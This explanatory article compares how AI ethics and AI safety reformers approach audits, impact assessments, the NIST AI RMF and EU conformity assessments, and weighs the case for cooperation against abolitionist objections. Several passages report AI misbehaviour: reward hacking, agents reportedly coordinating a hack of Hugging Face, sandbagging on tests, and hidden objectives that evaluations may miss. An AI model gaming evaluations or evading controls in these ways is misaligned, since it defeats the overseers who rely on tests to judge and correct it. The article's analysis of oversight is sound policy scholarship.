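# Cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety reformers on audits and standards

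## The two camps and the four instruments they share

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics work on harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers, and automated decisions that leave people without redress. People in AI safety work on severe or catastrophic harm that could result from people misusing advanced AI or losing control of it. The two groups have distrusted each other for years, but reformers in both ask for many of the same things, including independent audits, impact assessments, the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and the checks that the European Union's AI Act requires before some products go on sale.

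### Origins and quarrel

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, research on biased algorithms, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their tools shape each other. Much of its best-known work measures products already in use. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph was far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame a social system that encodes old inequities and spreads them.

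Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the worry behind AI safety to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the warning into an argument about human extinction, and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned part of it into engineering tasks, such as preventing reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of the field's motivation and money. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

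The quarrel is mostly about attention and funding. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, ethics researchers objected that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm the industry was already causing. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a philosophical version of this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our choices. A longtermist multiplies a small chance of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future lives, and the product outweighs any present injustice. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two approaches could in theory inform each other but will not while "one framework is designed to override the other".

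In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) suggest that the root of the dispute over priorities is a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. The safety side expects this to happen eventually if development continues, while the ethics side puts the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Since then, OpenAI agents have coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as mentioned in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It is now harder to treat misbehaving agents as a problem for the distant future.

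In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) expected to find each camp accusing the other of stealing attention, but found that the calls for the other camp to back away came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Häggström writes from the safety side, which may color this finding, but does report some safety complaints, mainly that ethics researchers want talk of extinction to stop without having shown that the risk is unreal.

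The evidence so far suggests that attention to catastrophe does not crowd out attention to present harm, at least in public opinion. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised fear of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about present problems. Häggström cites an earlier tally in which AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after the public alarm about extinction, though too much else changed that year to say why. Neither result shows how legislators divide their time, which is probably the ethics camp's main concern.

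The complaint about money is better supported. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a rough estimate of another $350 million for 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The nearest counterpart on the ethics side is Humanity AI, a pool of ten foundations. It has committed $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million in first-round grants, including $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research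 Institute, and another $10 million set aside for an open call. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, to a new research organisation.

This comparison is crude because Humanity AI also pays for journalism and education, and its member foundations make their own grants. A funding gap also doesn't prove that money was diverted from work on discrimination, because these figures don't show that the safety donors would otherwise have paid for that work.

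### A simplification, and a second division

Bristow and colleagues call the opposition between the camps a false binary. The stereotypes overlap, each camp disagrees internally, and many people hold a mix of views that fits neither. The usual labels are also misleading, since bias is not a "short-term" problem if it lasts for decades, and a wrongful arrest is a safety issue for the person arrested.

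Publication records suggest that researchers in the two camps share vocabulary much more readily than they collaborate. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used the vocabulary of both fields and so belong in some degree to both. But 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers into four modes of engagement and found that 95.4 per cent did not seriously engage with the other field.

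Each camp also includes both reformists and abolitionists. Reformists would let a technology be built and used under rules, checks and remedies. Abolitionists would ban, halt or dismantle the technology, or a particular use of it, instead of regulating it.

AlgorithmWatch, which develops tools that organisations can use to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, is an example of reformism in AI ethics. Reformists in AI safety include the researchers, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who want someone to "establish and enforce audit reporting standards independent of the firms being audited". Abolitionism in AI ethics appears even in a review of the literature on algorithm audits, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), which recommends working to abolish algorithms that serve already oppressive processes in criminal justice, rather than auditing and improving them. The plainest abolitionist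 in AI safety is Yudkowsky, whose 2023 article in *TIME* was titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

The split is not between supporters and opponents of audits. *Towards an Abolitionist AI* (2021) condemns predictive policing and algorithmic sentencing outright, yet lists audits among the tools that can help to dismantle such systems or reduce their harm. *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) borrows a distinction from the philosopher André Gorz that helps explain this position. A "reformist reform" is limited to improvements that an existing system can accommodate. A "non-reformist reform" is designed by starting from what people need and working back to a first step. An audit could be either. A police force may commission one to keep a tool in service, and campaigners may use the same findings to get the tool withdrawn.

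The balance between the two attitudes also depends on whether people build and govern algorithms or are subject to them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), which examines how organisations come to abandon algorithms, describes repair as a dominant response among those who build and govern them. People subject to them sometimes refuse, like the drivers who put stickers over Amazon's surveillance cameras. The labels also describe views about a particular use more than they describe a person, since someone can want face recognition off the streets and still be content with an audit of hiring software.

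### The four instruments

An audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. In a first-party audit, the developer's own staff do the work. In a second-party audit, it is someone with a stake in the transaction, typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, it is a body independent of the developer, such as a specialist testing firm or a university group. Audits may take place before release, at intervals afterwards, or after something goes wrong, and the criteria may come from a statute, a technical standard or the developer's own published policy. Failure can lead to an embarrassing report, a lost contract or a fine, depending on who ordered the audit and whether a law backs it. Independence is a matter of degree. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, looks at who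 controls the choice of systems, the questions and the disclosure of findings. An outside firm is only partly independent by that test if the developer sets the audit's scope and can keep the report secret.

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may harm and how to prevent that harm. The developer, or the organisation that will use the system, usually writes it before deployment. The criteria tend to be looser than an audit's. They list rights, groups or kinds of harm to consider, but seldom set a score to reach. This looseness can be useful, since Bogen finds that broad, exploratory inquiry can turn up harms nobody foresaw. However, it also means there is often no standard that a system can fail. A hospital that learns its triage software will serve some patients badly can redesign the software, drop it, or record the risk and go ahead, unless a law says otherwise.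 Where a law does require an assessment, failure to do one is the easiest violation to prove.

A voluntary risk-management framework is a guide that an organisation follows by choice to find and handle the risks of its systems. The leading example is the AI Risk Management Framework, or NIST AI RMF, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibility within the organisation, "map" covers the context of a system and the people it may affect, "measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers prioritising risks and acting on them. The organisation does this work itself throughout a system's life and decides how much risk to accept. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST imposes no penalty for ignoring it. It has legal force only where a statute, a regulator or a contract refers to it.

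A conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Under the AI Act it applies to "high-risk" systems, such as some that screen job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, either carries out the assessment itself or goes to a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has authorised to do assessments. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data and human oversight. A provider may follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that gives its users a presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. A system that fails cannot lawfully be sold, and authorities can order the correction or withdrawal of one already on sale. On paper this is the strictest of the four instruments,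 but a provider's self-assessment is close to a first-party audit.

### Three degrees of cooperation

People use "cooperation" to mean three different things, one of which is using the same instrument. A civil rights group might want a lender's model audited for racial disparity, while safety researchers want a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability) audited for how much it could help someone make a weapon. Both may cite the NIST framework without ever talking to each other. Even when the groups do meet, they may talk past one another, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe happening in standards meetings.

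Supporting the same law takes more commitment, because the groups must agree on a text and use some of their political influence to back it. Bristow and colleagues' examples of broad collaboration include open letters for bringing general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act and for protecting independent evaluators of AI models. Such a coalition can dissolve once the vote is over.

Working in one organisation means sharing staff, a budget or at least a membership. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI includes both camps in its name and mission. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but point out that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

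These distinctions matter to the central question about such alliances, which is whether institutional cooperation on audits, assessments and standards lasts longer than cooperation on bans. An alliance is durable if identifiable groups from both camps keep working together after a defeat, a change of government or a loss of public attention. A standard can easily remain in use after the people who wrote it have stopped working together, so the spread of audits does not by itself show that the alliance behind them has lasted. People from both camps may also campaign together again after losing a vote on a ban.

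## The case for cooperating through audits and standards

The reformist case borrows from a theory about how judges reach decisions. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that judges who disagree about basic values can still decide cases by making "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on who wins and on a narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper questions alone. Legislators often do the same. They can pass a law to protect endangered species even if some support it because they believe we have duties to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

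One of Sunstein's examples resembles the problem of writing an audit standard. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose whatever sentences would deter crime at an acceptable cost, but nobody had the evidence to do this in detail. The commission abandoned both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed.

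Sunstein sees several advantages in agreements like this. Busy people can reach them, and nobody has to attack anyone else's deepest beliefs to do so. The losers also "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has ruled out their theory and they may win next time. But agreement doesn't make an outcome good, and Sunstein accepts that the commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines.

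Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that the two camps cooperate on particular policies while keeping their own views. For example, both might support a rule that companies must keep records of what their AI systems do. Someone in AI ethics may want the records so that a person refused a benefit can find out why, while someone in AI safety may want them so that investigators can reconstruct how an AI agent got around its controls. Stix and Maas treat such an agreement as a stopgap and accept that it can be brittle.

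### The earlier attempts at a bridge

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were arguing over the wrong question. He proposed a different dividing line, between "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake, because both groups contain people of each kind. On this view, a researcher who studies racial bias in sentencing software and one who studies human extinction are allies, and their opponents are the engineers who don't consider social consequences their responsibility.

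Baum suggested three things that societalists could do together without either side giving anything up: persuade more AI researchers to care about social effects, do technical research that applies to AI of any capability, and improve policy. Policy work is the closest of these to audits. Legal scholars who learn about AI to regulate today's products can use that knowledge on later ones, and Baum says institutions for governing AI could stay relevant as the technology changes.

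Baum also advised starting with near-term issues because it is easier to win support for them. The advice is shrewd, but an ethics researcher could fairly read it as a recruitment plan, since Baum expects some people who join because of near-term problems to start worrying about long-term ones.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) makes a more reciprocal case. Policies and collaborations on present issues could affect long-term outcomes, so people worried about the long term have a reason to get involved now. People working on immediate problems could in turn use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

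The labels cause some of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers mix up four questions when they use "near-term" and "long-term": how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. An issue can be near-term on one question and long-term on another, as with bias that lasts for decades, and researchers who divide the field into two camps may neglect such issues because they belong to neither.

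Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of people arguing past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni rebutted Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't assume it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible at the time. They suspect that much of the wider divide comes from a tension between working on harms that are certain and harms that would be extreme.

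Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguish the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. This distinction is useful for audits because two people can accept an auditor's finding that a model gives usable advice on making a pathogen, and still disagree about how much public money that danger deserves compared with discrimination in hiring.

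### From principles to mechanisms

The bridging papers contained little about what the camps should build. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) listed proposals. The report had 59 authors, including Stix, Prunkl and ÓhÉigeartaigh. Ten gave OpenAI as an affiliation and five gave Google, so people from companies that would face audits helped write the proposals.

They started from the problem that AI companies had published ethics principles that outsiders couldn't check. They wanted companies to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning statements that evidence could show to be false. For example, a company would say "Our model's error rates for these two groups differ by less than one percentage point" rather than "We take fairness seriously."

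Brundage and colleagues recommended ten mechanisms for checking such claims. Four are institutional: third-party audits, red teaming (in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave), rewards for outsiders who find faults, and sharing information about incidents. Three concern software: audit trails, methods for understanding how a model reaches its outputs, and techniques that protect personal data during training. The other three concern hardware and include precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

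Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential, such as personal data and details that would help a criminal, but confidentiality also lets them escape scrutiny. An auditor can examine the confidential material and tell everyone else whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness are true. Some of the other mechanisms make auditing easier. For example, an auditor who knows that a company has far more computing power than it reported using can ask what the rest was for.

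The proposal for rewards explicitly covers both camps' concerns. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to pay people who report bias and safety problems, as software companies already do for security flaws. However, they warned that the two kinds of problem might need separate treatment because their causes, dangers and fixes differ. They also recognized that companies would hesitate to share incidents, because reporting a failure would embarrass them and the lessons would benefit others. They suggested that a neutral body could collect the reports and remove the names.

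The 2020 report's idea of a "regulatory market" has since grown into a campaign. In such a market, the government decides what results it wants, and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight needed to achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, one of the report's 59 authors, gave the keynote at a February 2026 workshop on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes the workshop, which was held at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Fathom quotes both Gemma Galdon Clavel, who audits algorithms at Eticas, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT as saying that impact is the only thing that should matter in evaluations.

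Fathom promotes IVOs, so the consensus it found in favour of them at its own workshop is unsurprising. But the participants acknowledged that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while some failures appear only after hundreds of turns of conversation. They also acknowledged that companies are not yet buying much independent assurance.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the reformist argument runs as follows:

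1. Both camps need access to AI systems, examiners whom the developer doesn't control, records of what happened, and consequences when an examination goes badly.
2. These are procedures, and they can serve more than one purpose.
3. People can therefore agree on them without first agreeing which harms matter most.
4. Once a government or an industry has set the procedures up, they persist when public attention moves elsewhere.

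The claim that the two groups share needs is the easiest to accept. Researchers who want to measure racial disparities need access to a company's systems as much as those who want to measure dangerous capabilities, and neither can learn much from the company's unsupported claims.

The claim about persistence has weaker support. Baum points to the durability of norms against slavery, racism and sexism, and to academia's growing approval of interdisciplinary research. But millions of people hold those norms as moral convictions, while an audit requirement may depend on one line in a budget. Sunstein offers a better reason to expect persistence when he remarks that treating legal precedents as settled frees people to deal with new matters. If an audit law works the same way, its supporters don't have to win the argument for audits again every year, and opponents have to make the effort to repeal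 it.

### What 3,550 papers have in common

If the two camps need the same procedures, there should be some sign of this in their research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for it in 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the full proceedings since 2018 of the field's two main conferences, AI, Ethics, and Society (833 papers) and Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (937). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review (383) and from the work of 35 laboratories and various individual researchers (1,397). They stopped collecting papers in July 2025 and worked from titles and abstracts.

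The two researchers first used software to find the words that distinguish the two fields and to group papers by topic. They used the results to list the risks and remedies that each field studies. The ethics lists had 60 kinds of risk and 79 kinds of remedy, and the safety lists had 56 and 70. One researcher then went through the papers in random order and gave each up to three labels. The researcher labelled every paper once from its own field's lists and once from the combined lists, which made overlaps visible because an ethics paper could receive a safety label.

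Only the ethics papers had much on algorithms that manage workers or recourse against automated decisions, and only the safety papers had much on AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven categories of risk that were similar in both fields, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, poor information about training data, malicious use, and weak governance, such as missing standards and a lack of international coordination.

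Several of the overlaps directly concern audits and standards, though the two fields approach them differently. In ethics papers, governance is mostly a way to establish who is liable and hold them to account, while in safety papers it is more often a way to gain assurance that a system will stay reliable throughout its life. Ethics researchers have developed methods for auditing systems, for instance to detect bias. Safety researchers also try to trace and limit harm, but with risk assessment frameworks and "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers in both fields ask where training data came from, ethics researchers often to find abusive material or somebody's intellectual property, and safety researchers to learn what a model has memorised and what it may be able to do.

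An audit designed by one camp alone would probably leave out a valuable method that the other uses. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, a method almost absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers inspect a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which the ethics researchers in the sample do not.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tested whether the fields are converging. They converted each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the two fields' embeddings year by year. The similarity has grown, with safety papers moving towards the average ethics paper more than the reverse. That would encourage reformists, but the researchers caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound more alike.

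The study also describes four ways the camps deal with their differences. In "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side. In "disengagement", they avoid discussing the tensions, often citing neutrality or the need to get on with technical work. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they attend the same conferences and standards meetings but divide the work without asking how the parts interact. In "critical bridging", they state their disagreements openly and still work together on something such as an evaluation or a standard.

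Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging and think shared problems are the most practical place to start. They hope closer ties between the communities will follow. They don't dismiss confrontation, which can reveal hidden assumptions and show whose evidence people take seriously.

An agreement on audits could end up as either of the last two modes. Suppose one camp writes a standard's chapter on fairness and the other writes its chapter on catastrophic misuse. Both can claim success, but perhaps nobody has checked whether a safeguard against misuse blocks legitimate requests from some groups more than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that issues at the intersection of the fields can be overlooked in this way.

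The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. Two conferences don't represent all of AI ethics, and the choice of laboratories may have skewed the safety sample. The study leaves out blog posts, where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. It treats the fields as a binary for convenience, and its methods can't fully capture what a paper's authors intend or how deeply they engage with a problem. The labels also rest on one person's reading.

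Most importantly, they studied papers rather than communities. They say that explaining the communities would take sociological and anthropological work, and that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of the hostility. The overlaps they found are therefore places where cooperation could start. Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authors stay within one camp, which suggests that shared problems have not yet produced much cooperation.

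### Deciding what the procedure covers

The weakest step in the reformist argument is the claim that people can agree on procedures without ranking harms. Sunstein distinguishes between agreeing on a particular result and agreeing on a general principle that someone must apply later. People who all favour racial equality still disagree about affirmative action. Legislators often create a regulatory agency by agreeing that its rules should be "reasonable" or "feasible", and leave others to work out what those words mean.

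"AI companies should undergo independent audits" is closer to a general principle than to a particular result. It leaves open which systems the auditors examine, which harms they look for, how much harm counts as a failure, and what happens to a company that fails. Suppose a regulator can pay for 1,000 hours of work on a new model. The more hours auditors spend testing whether it helps people make weapons, the fewer they have to test whether it treats job applicants fairly. Whoever divides up the hours is ranking the harms, and the coalition behind the audit never agreed on how to rank them.

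Sometimes nobody will deliberately choose what an audit covers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones that tend to matter more to society. Auditors with little time will probably measure whatever already has an accepted test, so more of the audit will cover the concerns of the camp with better benchmarks. Copying average past practice, as the Sentencing Commission did, would have the same defect.

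Reformers can also agree on an audit without settling what should follow from its findings. Brundage and colleagues note that even when someone proves a developer's claim false, the people harmed may lack the power to force a correction. An ethics campaigner who expected the audit to get a system withdrawn could find that the law requires only a report.

Reformists can reply that a legislature can require both sets of tests and make the developer pay for them, which eases the competition for testing time. Secure access, good records and legal protection for examiners are useful whichever harm comes first. And a camp that loses a decision about scope can try again when the standard comes up for revision.

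That last reply works only if the losing side can still take part in the revision. It is also less comforting in this dispute than in most, because people who think the neglected risk could kill everyone will not want to wait for the next edition, and neither will people whose neighbours the police are arresting because of a bad algorithm.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people who disagree about an abstraction can move to something more particular. For audits, this would mean agreeing on the systems, harms, tests and penalties before campaigning for the law. Reformers would lose supporters this way, because every detail gives someone a reason to leave. But a broad coalition that has agreed only on the word "audit" will face the same disagreements later, when a committee drafts the standard and some coalition members may no longer be taking part.

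## The case against, from those who prefer bans or separate rules

Some critics would reject the alliance even if its members agreed on every detail of the audit. Abolitionists in AI ethics think audits lend respectability to systems that nobody should build. Abolitionists in AI safety think no test can show that an AI more capable than its testers is safe. Some reformists support audits but want separate ones for present and catastrophic harms, because they expect the other camp's concerns to displace or obscure their own.

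### Making bad systems respectable

Suppose a police force buys software to predict which residents will commit crimes. Some residents say the police shouldn't make such predictions at all. The city hires an auditor, who finds that the software is wrong more often about Black residents. The vendor fixes this, and the software passes its next audit. Residents who still object now have to explain what is wrong with a certified product, even though the city has never debated whether the police should make such predictions.

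Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, draws a historical parallel in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), using political scientist Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined their "right to safety" as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that condemning lawless violence made lawful violence look legitimate. The goal shifted from ending violence to modernising the police, and many reformers were left asking only whether officials had followed proper procedure when they searched, jailed or executed someone. Chen says the reforms increased America's prison population, though they were meant to serve equality.

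Chen fears that "AI safety" will have a similar effect. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris used the phrase to cover both threats to humanity and threats to vulnerable people, a convenient way to please both camps. But people who object to mass data collection, or to the way AI weakens workers, could be limited to enforcing "a routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation" under this label.

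The parallel explains how a reform can entrench what it was supposed to change, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens. America's prisons filled for many reasons, and Chen doesn't show that Black Americans would have done better if Truman's officials had insisted on something more radical. Chen also credits the people who strengthen privacy and reduce bias with making AI safer. Chen's own institute, Data & Society, takes part in audit policy. Its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) advised the US government on audits, assessments and certifications. So Chen objects mainly to the broad political banner.

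The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, made a more detailed case in 2023 for moving beyond audits. It criticises audits, impact assessments and rules on access to company data because all three are procedural. Companies have to inspect, document or disclose things but don't have to stop doing anything in particular, and a rich company can treat this as a cost of doing business. The examination also tends to cover the technical system and leave out the business model. AI Now borrows a question from Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, two critics of research on algorithmic fairness, that the auditor in the police example never had to answer: if a system did its job perfectly, would it be just?

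AI Now's best evidence that audits displace stricter rules is industry's support for milder measures. At a congressional hearing in 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce said, "We believe it's premature to get into prescriptive regulation", and praised NIST's voluntary approach. Several large companies had also built their own auditing tools. Two of them, Twitter and Microsoft, then got rid of ethics teams, which suggests that a company's internal checks may offer little protection when its priorities change.

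However, Crenshaw's testimony shows only what the Chamber preferred. It doesn't show that Congress would have passed firm prohibitions if nobody had proposed a voluntary framework. A mandatory audit is also harder for a company to ignore than voluntary guidance.

AI Now is more persuasive when it asks what auditors are looking for. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a phrase so broad that an auditor can concentrate on whatever threatens the company least. The accountancy firm Deloitte proposed using its own methods because the law didn't specify any. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first firms to audit algorithms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any standard audit.

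The AI Now Institute still supports some inspections of AI. It prefers investigations that address a narrow legal question, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the algorithms behind the travel site Trivago. It also praises third-party audits, by which it means audits by people who have no contract with the company. Its examples include the 2018 study of face-analysis software and an investigation of criminal sentencing software by the news organisation ProPublica, both of which helped to start campaigns. But its *2023 Landscape Confronting Tech Power* (2023) calls for bright-line rules and for abandoning popular policies that fail to address differences in power.

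Critics call audits that provide cover "audit-washing". Goodman and Tréhu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that a badly designed audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was meant to reduce. But they argue for reform, concluding that audits could hold companies accountable if governments and auditors adopted much better standards.

Farley and Lansang (2025) take up that idea in *AI Auditing*, using financial auditing as a model. They want the government to require audits, professional auditors to carry them out against established standards, and officials to oversee the auditors. This would deal with many of the complaints about audit-washing, but it wouldn't help the residents in the police example, because even an excellent auditor can certify a system that shouldn't exist.

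*Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023) comes closer to meeting their objection. Courts often don't recognise algorithmic harm as something a person can sue over, but the paper argues that a law on impact assessments could give the public procedural rights to see an organisation's documents and contest its decisions. This would work only if the law gave people adequate standing to go to court. Residents could then use the assessment to challenge the purchase itself. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) similarly want to extend auditing into a wider system for holding developers to account.

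The objection that audits lend legitimacy to the systems they examine is strong against audits that can only recommend improvements. It is weaker where an audit can get a system withdrawn, or where the law bans the worst uses and requires audits for the rest. AI Now would still worry that audits take up energy campaigners could have spent on bans. That's plausible, but AI Now doesn't measure the effect, and audits could instead help campaigns for bans if they keep exposing scandals.

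### Certificates for systems nobody can test

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, used to work mainly on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. It now thinks companies will build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves that problem, and says "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment.

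This position leaves little room for a certificate of safety. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of MIRI, explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure doesn't show that it is unable, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. A certificate based on the first score would have badly understated what the model could do.

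Barnett and Thiergart distinguish two kinds of danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, testers only need to be better than the criminals at finding its dangerous abilities. That is difficult, especially if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, but possible in principle. If the worry is that the model will act against people's wishes on its own, testers have to find every dangerous ability the model itself could find, and the model may be better than they are at using its abilities.

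A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. One proposed remedy is to train the model on examples of the task until its real ability shows, but nobody can write examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Testers can also give a model a chance to do harm when it seems that nobody is watching. Harmful behaviour would be revealing, but a model that behaves well may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test.

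Companies could test for milder "precursor" abilities so that they can stop well before a model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the milder abilities may not come first. A new technique could produce the milder and the dangerous abilities at once, and a dangerous model could do damage inside the company before the company ran its pre-release tests.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* applies a similar argument to frameworks that governments and others adopted up to early 2026. Some of these frameworks require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and the paper argues that watching a model's behaviour can't provide it. Some auditors also acknowledge the problem. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, lists false confidence and safety-washing among the risks of auditing in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*.

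The most hostile version of this case comes from an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* accuses evaluators of reversing the burden of proof. It argues that companies should have to prove their research is safe, because experts have warned that AI could kill everyone, but that evaluators let them carry on until somebody else proves a particular model is dangerous. The adviser knows of no model that a company had to delay or withhold because of an external evaluation. The essay also says evaluators aren't independent, because companies decide whether they get access, and insiders fear losing it if they criticise a company in public.

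The AI Now Institute has a similar complaint. In September 2026 its co-executive director, Amba Kak, called for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", according to the institute. The two groups disagree about which harms matter, but both see audits' reliance on the industry's permission as a weakness.

Some readers of the ControlAI adviser's essay gave reformist replies. One pointed out that AI laws do exist, including the EU AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Texas, and thought evaluators had helped to pass them. The same reader compared AI to medicines. American drug companies once sold what they liked, and the government didn't make them prove that a drug was both safe and effective until 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker rules. Another reader argued that a legislature can regulate more easily when competent evaluators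 already exist, because the law then only has to make companies use them.

The drug comparison supports the reformists on how regulation grows, but it also shows that AI audits lack the power to keep a product off the market. A company that can't show its drug is safe and effective can't sell it. *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that OpenAI supports mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models but says the evaluators should not be allowed to "approve or block deployments". Abolitionists can cite this position as a strong example of oversight that can't stop a release.

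The abolitionist groups' demands for audits are less extreme than the ControlAI essay might suggest. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* says "we desperately need regulations to require standardized safety evaluations". PauseAI hopes countries will adopt the same tests and red lines, and that this will lead to a treaty. It wants a global halt to developing more powerful models when tests show dangerous abilities are close. In an earlier proposal, PauseAI (2024) wanted an international agency to approve both large training runs and deployments, but warned that relying entirely on evaluations "is not enough".

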